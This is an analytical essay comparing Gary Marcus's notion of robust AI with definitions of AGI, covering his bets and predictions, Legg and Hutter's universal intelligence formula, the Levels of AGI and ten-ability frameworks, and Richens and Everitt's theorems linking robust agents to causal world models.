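The best demonstration of reasoning that Marcus could find came from CYC, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and intended. But its engineers had translated the story into logic by hand, and the project had taken thousands of person-years and produced modest commercial results. No system could build a model of the story from the text by itself and reason with it.

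Marcus calls hybrids necessary for robust intelligence "but not sufficient". Most possible hybrids would not be robust, just as most computer programs are not web browsers. He allows that even the four prerequisites together may not be enough. He also recommends ordinary engineering practices such as redundancy.

### How far robust AI falls short of AGI

Marcus saw AGI as more ambitious and more "unbounded" than robust AI. The Next Web took him to mean that the gap between them was large, and concluded that "human-level" machines were much further away than robust AI. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his definition of robust AI, which requires what people expect of an ordinary adult.

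Marcus also links robust AI to general intelligence in other parts of the paper. He wants hybrids to be a central focus of "research towards general intelligence". He also repeats a recipe from *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, for reaching common sense and "ultimately general intelligence". The recipe has the same main ingredients as his plan for robust AI. Robust AI could still be a stage on the way to general intelligence rather than the same goal, but he sees both as lying in the same direction.

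The paper also contains a lower standard. Marcus describes the intelligence of his own children, aged five and a half and seven, as mostly robust. When he asked whether an elephant would fit on a mat, the older one said it depended on the size of the mat. If a young child's intelligence counts as robust, a system could have robust AI and still fall well short of an adult. Marcus probably means that the children know less than adults but have few strange gaps in their understanding. But his formal definition refers to an adult, and a system that met it in full would be very close to human-level general intelligence.

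Marcus defines robust AI as "not necessarily" self-improving, so a robust system may or may not improve itself. Because the definition does not exclude self-improvement, it does not separate robust AI from human-level general intelligence in the way the proposed equation suggests.

Marcus does require robust AI to learn. He imagines a new gadget called a Framulator, which people would quickly learn to use, and says that machines must be able to do the same because the world keeps changing. He hopes that progress on the four prerequisites will lead to a self-sufficient learner, "like a bright school child". This learning happens while the system is in use and does not require it to redesign itself.

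### Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI

Two years later, Marcus defined AGI in a way that makes the overlap much easier to judge. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet against Musk's prediction of AGI by 2029. His definition requires an AGI to be "flexible and general", with "resourcefulness and reliability" that match or exceed those of human intelligence.

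| Feature | Robust AI (2020) | AGI (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A wide range of problems | General |
| Adaptability | Flexible reasoning and transfer | Flexible and resourceful |
| Dependability | Systematic and reliable | As reliable as human intelligence, or more so |
| Standard | An ordinary adult | Human intelligence, or beyond |
| Self-improvement | Optional | Not mentioned |

The two definitions require almost the same qualities, and neither requires superhuman ability or self-improvement. AGI was "unbounded" in the 2020 paper but is not in the 2022 definition, so a robust AI with the abilities of an ordinary adult would come close to meeting the later definition.

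The terms of the bet point the same way. Marcus listed five things that he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

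Musk would win if AI did at least three of the five tasks, and in 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three. Marcus says that ordinary untrained people can do three of the five. An AI with only the abilities of an ordinary adult could therefore win the bet for Musk, even if it couldn't write code or formalise a proof.

In 2023, however, Marcus held AGI to a higher standard than ordinary human performance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been happy with Marcus's definition in 2022, but now described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Marcus objected that this was less ambitious. People are bad at arithmetic with long numbers, but nobody would accept a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He thought that an AGI should do what people ask of it, and recognize and decline what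 it can't do. Few ordinary adults would meet that standard all the time, so on this reading AGI has to be more reliable than robust AI.

In the 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence" across many environments, which brings it even closer to robust AI. But they also include "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards and criticise language models for lacking persistent goals. This is another difference from the 2020 definition of robust AI, which doesn't mention goals. A system that only solved the problems people gave it could therefore meet that definition.

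In Marcus's usage, robust AI and AGI differ somewhat in how reliable and autonomous the system must be, but not in self-improvement, which he never makes a requirement for AGI.

### The GPT-2 examples and scale

An obvious objection to Marcus's paper is that newer models have overcome many of the failures he described. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions had fixed most of the flaws in Marcus's lists. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and did significantly better. Alexander saw no reason why this progress could not continue until language models could answer every reasoning question a person can.

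Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely but that the models still had no cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. The bet wouldn't have settled much, since a determined search will also find mistakes in people. A fairer test of robust AI would compare the system's error rate with that of ordinary adults on problems that weren't chosen to make the system fail.

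Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is too small a sample to prove anything, but the result suggests that a human mind can fail some of these questions.

He also questioned whether reasoning comes as naturally to adults as Marcus assumes. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears were there, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. The man may well have been robust in his own surroundings, since refusing to guess about a distant place is not a failure of common sense. Even so, the standard of an "ordinary adult" does not specify which adult or which problems.

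Underlying the debate, Marcus and Alexander disagree about where cognitive models come from. Marcus had compared waiting for them to emerge from more text to "waiting for a miracle". Alexander thinks a brain may start by matching patterns and gradually develop models of the world as it gets larger and sees more. As evidence, he notes that humans and chimpanzees diverged only about five million years ago, which is enough time for brains to grow but probably not for a fundamentally new design to evolve. He was "close to 50-50" on this theory and argued only that Marcus had not ruled it out.

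### The goal and the architecture

A more serious objection is that Marcus ties a goal to his preferred way of reaching it. He defines robust AI by what a system can do, but his prerequisites concern what is inside it. An ordinary neural network that did everything the definition requires would be robust AI even if it contained no symbols.

Readers who discussed the paper online in 2020 made a similar point about understanding. AlphaZero, a later Go program from DeepMind, reliably beats people even though nobody can say exactly how it reasons. Marcus could reply that Go is a closed domain. The readers also found it odd that he presented hybrids as an alternative to current research, since many of the hybrids he cited fit easily within deep learning.

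Marcus gives a partial answer. A neural network might carry out symbol manipulation without its designers knowing, so researchers would have to check whether its internal parts correspond to variables and operations on them. He would count such a correspondence as a success for both neural networks and symbols, but if none existed, he would count that as a defeat for symbol manipulation. This makes his claim testable in principle, though he admits that the correspondence may be very hard to find. He calls the claim a "strong bet", which is fair, because neither the copying task nor GPT-2's mistakes can establish that every robust system must contain symbols.

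### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus still thinks scale alone is not enough. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the view that "scaling is all you need" and point to continuing problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. Neurosymbolic AI is the usual name for hybrids of neural networks and symbols. In Antithesis' stage interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus said AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while publicly maintaining that scale would be enough.

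Marcus's best recent evidence is a robotics experiment at Tufts University, which he reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers compared a hybrid with models that turn images and instructions directly into a robot's movements, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack under strict rules. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which were new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78% of the time and the others always failed. This is a clear gain in robustness to one kind of change. But the puzzle's fixed rules suit a symbolic planner, so the result is little evidence of how a hybrid would handle the open-ended problems in Marcus's definition.

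Marcus's claim that the industry has adopted his approach depends on what counts as a hybrid. According to an Infobae opinion column, *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he includes the conventional software that companies have wrapped around their models since late 2023. This software, called a harness, carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model issues a request and the program carries it out.

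A harness is symbolic in the sense that all conventional software is. According to Infobae, it manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject, and the model still supplies the knowledge. Combining the two satisfies a loose version of Marcus's first prerequisite but does much less to meet the other three, which were supposed to give AI systems explicit knowledge of causes and a way to reason about particular situations.

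The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, worked through these environments by writing itself compact symbolic notes on the positions and lengths of moving parts and on what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question is still how robust this ability is, and that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

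Astra's notes support Marcus's view that such models are useful. They may also support Alexander's view that the models can emerge from training, which Marcus had considered very unlikely. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this ability came from training and how much from deliberate design. The surrounding software certainly mattered. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one.

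### His predictions

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions from December 2022 about GPT-4 had largely held, both for GPT-4 and for all the models released in 2024. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. These are his own assessments, and a forecast that AGI will not arrive within a year is fairly safe.

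For 2026, Marcus predicted more work on neurosymbolic AI and world models, and Astra and the Tufts experiment partly support that prediction. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but he was wrong about the disagreement. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus replied that such claims confuse the debate unless people first define AGI. He thought that Astra still fell short of the conventional definitions because it had improved greatly in some areas, such as programming, without showing the same ability in every area.

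## Robustness as part of what general intelligence means

Marcus's objection to calling Astra AGI depends on the view that a system with great strengths and unpredictable gaps is not general, however many subjects it covers. On this view, robustness is part of AGI by definition, and a robust AI with an adult's abilities would be a human-level AGI.

### The argument from ordinary variations

Having an ability includes being able to use it when a problem varies in ordinary ways. If a pupil could add 7 and 5 when the numbers were in black ink but not when they were in blue, a teacher would conclude that the pupil had not learned to add and had perhaps memorised the worksheet.

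General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to deal with a wide range of situations, including new ones. A reworded question or a game paddle placed a few pixels higher is among the mildest of new situations. A system that fails on such changes is less general than its test scores suggest, because it can handle fewer situations.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a 2025 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes. A model that can answer correctly without the relevant information is probably relying on some regularity in the test. In another experiment, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings.

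The argument supports only as much robustness as people have. Adults misread blurred signs, fall for tricks and make more mistakes when they are tired. If human-level intelligence includes robustness, it includes an adult's robustness to ordinary changes, but not stable performance against every attacker or in every circumstance.

### An average over all environments

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected informal definitions from experts, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted an absolute measure because an IQ score only compares a person with other people, and the distribution of machine performance keeps changing as technology advances.

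In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In Breakout, for instance, the agent moves the paddle, sees the new screen and collects points. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine, like a laboratory rat, may not understand instructions. The agent has to find out what the task is as well as how to do it.

The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

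$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

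Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this definition as having "robustness and generalization at its core". It does require generalization, because no agent can score well by mastering one game. But it requires robustness only to a limited extent, because the formula is a weighted sum, so good results in one place can make up for failure in another.

Suppose three toy environments have shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. One agent gets the full reward in the first two and nothing in the third, for a total of 0.375. A second agent gets 0.9 in all three, for a total of about 0.338. The first agent counts as more intelligent although it fails completely in one environment.

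The same happens with small variations. Suppose moving the paddle in Breakout adds 10 bits to the shortest program for the game. The altered game then has 1/1024 of the original's weight, so failing at it barely lowers an agent's score. There may be up to 1,024 variations of that length, and failing at all of them could lower the score as much as failing at the original game, but failing at a scattered few would make little difference. Marcus calls this pattern of scattered gaps pointillistic intelligence.

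The formula also does not measure consistency. $V$ is an expected value, so an agent that gets the full reward on half of its attempts and nothing on the rest scores the same as one that always gets half the reward.

Scoring a program by its worst result instead of the sum would not help. For any program that always responds the same way to the same history, there is an environment that predicts its next action and rewards only a different one, so every such program would score zero. A worst-case standard needs a limited domain, as in the engineering view.

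*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The objection seems right for robust AI. A hospital ward takes a very long program to simulate, so it would get almost no weight. The measure is also hard to turn into a test because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

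The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter had defined earlier. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. It learns about its surroundings from experience, but the rule it learns by never changes. Perfect intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense therefore involves learning during use but not self-improvement.

### Levels of performance and generality

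Later definitions return to people as the standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a grid with two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks, and a system is either narrow or general. Performance is how well the system does compared with people, and it has five levels above ordinary software:

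- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A skilled adult is someone who has the skill being tested, so researchers would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people have meant by AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, as "Emerging AGI".

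To reach a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but it can still have large gaps. If there were 100 tasks, a system could match the median skilled adult on 60, fail the other 40, and still count as a Competent AGI.

Even so, Morris and colleagues do consider reliability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is "not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. They also require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask a person for help, which is one way to be dependable without being able to do everything. But the grid has no separate scale for reliability, and a percentile for average performance doesn't show whether errors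 are predictable.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure AGI. Its co-authors include Marcus and his former debating opponent Bengio. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

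| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores of zero for memory storage are the most clearly relevant to robust AI. In one test, the system meets several invented people and has to recall, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, which of them was the botanist. In another, it learns a procedure for cleaning up data and has to apply it a week later. The questions come in a new session, so a system can't pass by keeping everything in its context, and an AGI in this sense must therefore learn while it is being used.

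In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so they are a poor guide to newer systems. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this test to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which Astra later did well.

Adding up the ten scores creates the same difficulty as Legg and Hutter's sum. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the way of averaging:

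$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are the scores for the $n$ abilities, and $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 91, but the result drops to 79 as $p$ approaches 0 and to 53 at $p = -1$.

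Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published score.) A score of zero would break the formula when $p$ is zero or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the number chosen somewhat affects the result.

Fourati's measure penalises imbalance between abilities, which is not quite the same as a lack of robustness. A system could score 95 on all ten abilities and still have scattered, unpredictable gaps within each one. The criticism also applies only to partial scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so a system with a serious weakness anywhere does not qualify as AGI, whatever its average.

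### Does the ten-ability definition require robustness?

In the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, robustness is a condition for passing many of the tests for AGI, but it is not one of the ten abilities and earns no points of its own. This supports a weaker claim than the one made by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who say that Hendrycks and colleagues reaffirmed robustness, dependable generalization and "resistance to systematic failure" as essential criteria for AGI.

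For example, a system gets full marks for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of a standard set of word problems, "subject to memorization and robustness checks". Testers can reword the questions or use similar ones that the system has not seen. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these checks mainly because AI companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests.

Some requirements are more direct. To pass image recognition, a system must score over 85% on ordinary photographs and 90% on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unusual forms such as paintings and cartoons. To get the points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts), it must give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet.

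The paper doesn't specify how far performance may drop when a question changes. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, it gives a target and some modifiers but no tolerance. The pass marks also don't depend on which questions a system gets wrong. One system might miss only the hardest 4% of word problems, and another a random 4%. Both would pass the arithmetic test, although only the first has the kind of reliability Marcus wanted.

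The definition therefore requires some robustness, but mostly as a safeguard against cheating. How demanding this requirement is depends on how strict the testers are, and lenient testers might only reword a few questions.

### Definitions that leave reliability out

Not everyone accepts that AGI has to be dependable. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can outperform people on average while failing in ways that no person would. For example, a translation program might finish a thousand documents in the time a person needs for ten, but garble thirty of them at random. If checking is cheap, an employer may well prefer the program. Under an economic definition, reliability counts only as far as customers will pay for it, so it would matter a great deal in surgery and much less in drafting advertisements.

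OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold for general intelligence of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent.

A better argument for leaving reliability out is that we treat it as a separate virtue in people. A brilliant mathematician who often makes slips is still intelligent, so it seems unfair to demand steadiness from machines as part of intelligence. This comparison shows that general intelligence is compatible with a fair number of errors, but not that it is compatible with failing whenever a familiar problem looks slightly different. Even an erratic mathematician can normally still solve a problem when someone changes the names in it.

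A more radical objection is that people are the wrong standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is specialised for tasks that mattered in evolution and only seems general because people can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who plays far worse than an ordinary chess program. Many animals also do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

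Yann LeCun and his co-authors propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of AGI. Such intelligence can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They emphasize how quickly a system learns new tasks. LeCun is a prominent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. That is true, but a definition of human-level intelligence doesn't require that the brain could learn anything computable. It only has to specify the range of tasks that people can handle, whether or not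 "general" is the best word for that range.

Some of their criticisms of other definitions are less convincing. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives all problems equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more. The definition may still be infeasible, because AIXI is impossible to build. They also fault Morris and colleagues for putting performance ahead of adaptation, although Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

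The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence does not explicitly include reliability, but Goldfeder and colleagues predict that users will neglect models that are too unreliable in the domains that matter. They see specialisation as the better way to meet this demand for reliability, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks will usually do worse at each one.

### The definitions compared

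| Definition | Breadth | Human standard | Reliability | Learning | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's robust AI | A wide range of problems | An ordinary adult | Required | Required | Optional |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | None | Only average reward counts | Needed for a high score | Not required |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
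| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | Most cognitive tasks | The median skilled adult | Partly, within performance | Required | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Partly, as a condition of many tests | Required | A separate category |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Anything important, including things people can't do | Better than people | Not mentioned | Central | Not mentioned |

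Robust AI comes closest to being equivalent to human-level AGI under Marcus's own 2022 definition of AGI, which requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, a system that scored 100% under strict testing would come close to being robust AI, because it would have an adult's breadth, remember what it learned last week and cope with reworded questions. But a robust AI with an ordinary adult's abilities would score below 100%, because full marks in mathematics require calculus with several variables, which most adults can't do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person and not merely someone with a college degree.

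On Morris and colleagues' grid, robust AI and human-level general intelligence are not equivalent. An ordinary adult has no training in most skilled work, so a robust AI that was only as good as an ordinary adult might not reach the median of skilled adults on most tasks. It would then be rated "Emerging", the same level as ChatGPT in 2023, although ChatGPT was far less dependable. Conversely, a "Competent AGI" could fail a large minority of tasks and so not be robust.

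The equation also fails for the other three definitions. Legg and Hutter's measure is a continuous scale that doesn't mark a human level. An erratic system can count as AGI under the economic definition, and both that definition and superhuman adaptable intelligence require more than an ordinary adult's ability.

None of these definitions requires self-improvement. Morris and colleagues mention recursive self-improvement only among the risks that some people associate with AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all AI research and development without human input and produce much more advanced systems. They note that this and other strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI.

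The words "without self-improvement" in the equation are therefore either redundant or wrong. If they mean that the system doesn't need to improve itself, they remove nothing from AGI, because AGI never required self-improvement. If they mean that the system must be unable to improve itself, they exclude some systems that Marcus's definition of robust AI allows.

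## Does robustness to many kinds of change require general intelligence?

Training the digit reader on some changes did little to prepare it for others, and nobody could train a system on every change an adult copes with in a year. This suggests that a system can be robust to many kinds of change only if it has learned how its surroundings work.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This is the strongest argument that broad robustness requires general intelligence, although the theorem only concerns causal knowledge.

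### Regret, interventions and causal models

In a hypothetical factory, a pump can develop two faults, a blocked filter and an overheated motor. Each morning, an agent that can't see either fault decides whether to run a standby pump for the day. Each fault reduces output by 2 units unless the standby pump is running, and running it reduces output by 1 unit.

Regret is how much worse the agent does, on average, than the best possible policy. If the best policy loses 0.8 units a day and the agent loses 1, its regret is 0.2 units a day.

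An intervention is a change somebody makes from outside, such as cleaning the filter every morning so that it is always clear. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change one variable without regard to the others, and mixtures of them, such as cleaning the filter on a third of days. They treat a distribution shift as the result of such interventions.

A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Suppose the filter is blocked on 25% of days. The motor overheats on 50% of days when the filter is blocked and on 25% of days when it is not. The diagram has one arrow, from the filter to the motor.

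Records of past faults would show that a dirty filter and an overheating motor tend to occur together, but they would be equally consistent with overheating making the filter dirty. Which one causes the other matters when somebody intervenes, because cleaning the filter makes overheating less likely, while cooling the motor does not clean the filter.

### How the agent's choices reveal the arrow

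Running the standby pump gains 2 units per fault and loses 1 unit regardless, so the net gain is −1 with no faults, +1 with one and +3 with both.

Suppose the factory's engineers keep the filter clear every day. The motor still overheats on some share $p$ of days, so the expected gain is $2p-1$. The agent leaves the standby pump off, which shows only that $p$ is below one half. To find $p$ exactly, the engineers mix in some days on which they also overheat the motor, when the gain is certain to be +1. They tell the agent the proportions but not which kind of day it is. As they add more of these days, running the standby pump becomes more worthwhile, and eventually the agent switches. An agent with no regret switches when the original kind of day makes up two thirds of the total. At that point both decisions are equally good, so

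$$\tfrac{2}{3}(2p-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = 0$$

and therefore $p = 0.25$. The same method works for other interventions:

| What the engineers fix | What they mix it with | Share of fixed days at the switch | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter clear | Filter clear, motor hot | 2/3 | Motor hot on 25% of days |
| Filter blocked | No faults | 1/3 | Motor hot on 50% of days |
| Motor cool | Motor cool, filter blocked | 2/3 | Filter blocked on 25% of days |
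| Motor hot | No faults | 2/5 | Filter blocked on 25% of days |

The causal model has an arrow from the filter to the motor, but not the reverse, because changing the filter changes the motor's chance of overheating, while changing the motor doesn't affect the filter. Someone who knew the costs and saw only the agent's decisions, never a fault, could recover the whole causal model.

Richens and Everitt's proof extends this method to any finite number of variables. It starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff. For each one, an observer fixes the other variables, finds where the agent switches, and solves for one unknown probability. The observer can then use these results to work out the probabilities for those variables' causes, and so on back through the diagram.

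The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Running the standby pump must not cool the motor, for example. Image classification meets this condition, but most robotics does not.
- No single policy may be best in every environment. If the standby pump cost nothing to run, the agent could always run it, and its choices would reveal nothing.
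- The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables. It may know which change has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it also needs when nobody tells it about the change.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but has no effect on its average.

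Real agents have some regret, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. Suppose the pump agent switches at the points in the table but may have a regret of up to 0.1 units. An observer can conclude only that the motor overheats on 17.5% to 32.5% of days with a clear filter and 35% to 65% with a blocked one. The ranges don't overlap, so the filter must affect the motor. With a regret of up to 0.2, the ranges widen to 10–40% and 20–80%, and the observer can no longer be sure that the filter affects the motor. In general, the errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and weak causal links are the first to become undetectable.

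Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They limited the agent's regret to a percentage of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before any shift. At a limit of 30%, the method found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agent by computing the best decision and choosing at random whenever the worse one stayed within the limit. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a causal model from an agent that sometimes makes the worse decision, but it doesn't show that trained AI systems contain such a model.

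### From many shifts to many goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover tasks in which the agent's actions change its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers these tasks. It is partly a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model.

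Their agent pursues goals with up to $n$ steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of actions or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer gives it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The error in the observer's estimate $\hat{P}$ is limited by

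$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent handles goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the formula puts the estimate for a result with a 50% chance within 10 percentage points of the truth. For a result with a 1% chance, the error can be about 2 points, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without having learned that some rare events are possible, and rare events often matter most for robustness. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing useful from agents that pursue only immediate results.

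Unlike the 2024 theorem, the sequel is about breadth of goals. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the probabilities never change, so there is no distribution shift. The 2024 theorem shows that robustness requires a causal model, and the sequel shows that competence at many goals requires a predictive one. Together, the results don't show that robustness requires generality, because two abilities can both require a model of the environment without one requiring the other.

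A further extension suggests that having a world model is even weaker evidence of generality. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything. It also proves that an observer needs to test only goals that combine two subgoals, so less general agents contain enough information for a world model.

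### A model of one environment

The pump agent satisfies the theorem with very little knowledge and without general intelligence. Its causal model consists of one arrow and three probabilities, and a short program could use them to calculate the best decision after any change to the filter or motor.

Richens and Everitt show that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, but the model need not exist as a separate part of the agent. A long table of correct decisions would contain the same information, whether the agent worked out the decisions or an engineer typed them in.

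The causal model does give the agent some generality. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent can use it to make good decisions for any other objective that depends on the same variables. The pump agent's three probabilities would also help it decide how many spare motors to order, but not help it detect a burglar, because that depends on different variables.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of variables. A flood in the pump room would add a variable rather than change the value of an existing one, such as the filter or the motor, and Richens and Everitt say that changes to the set of variables don't fit naturally into their framework. Yet people have this kind of surprise in mind when they expect an adult to cope.

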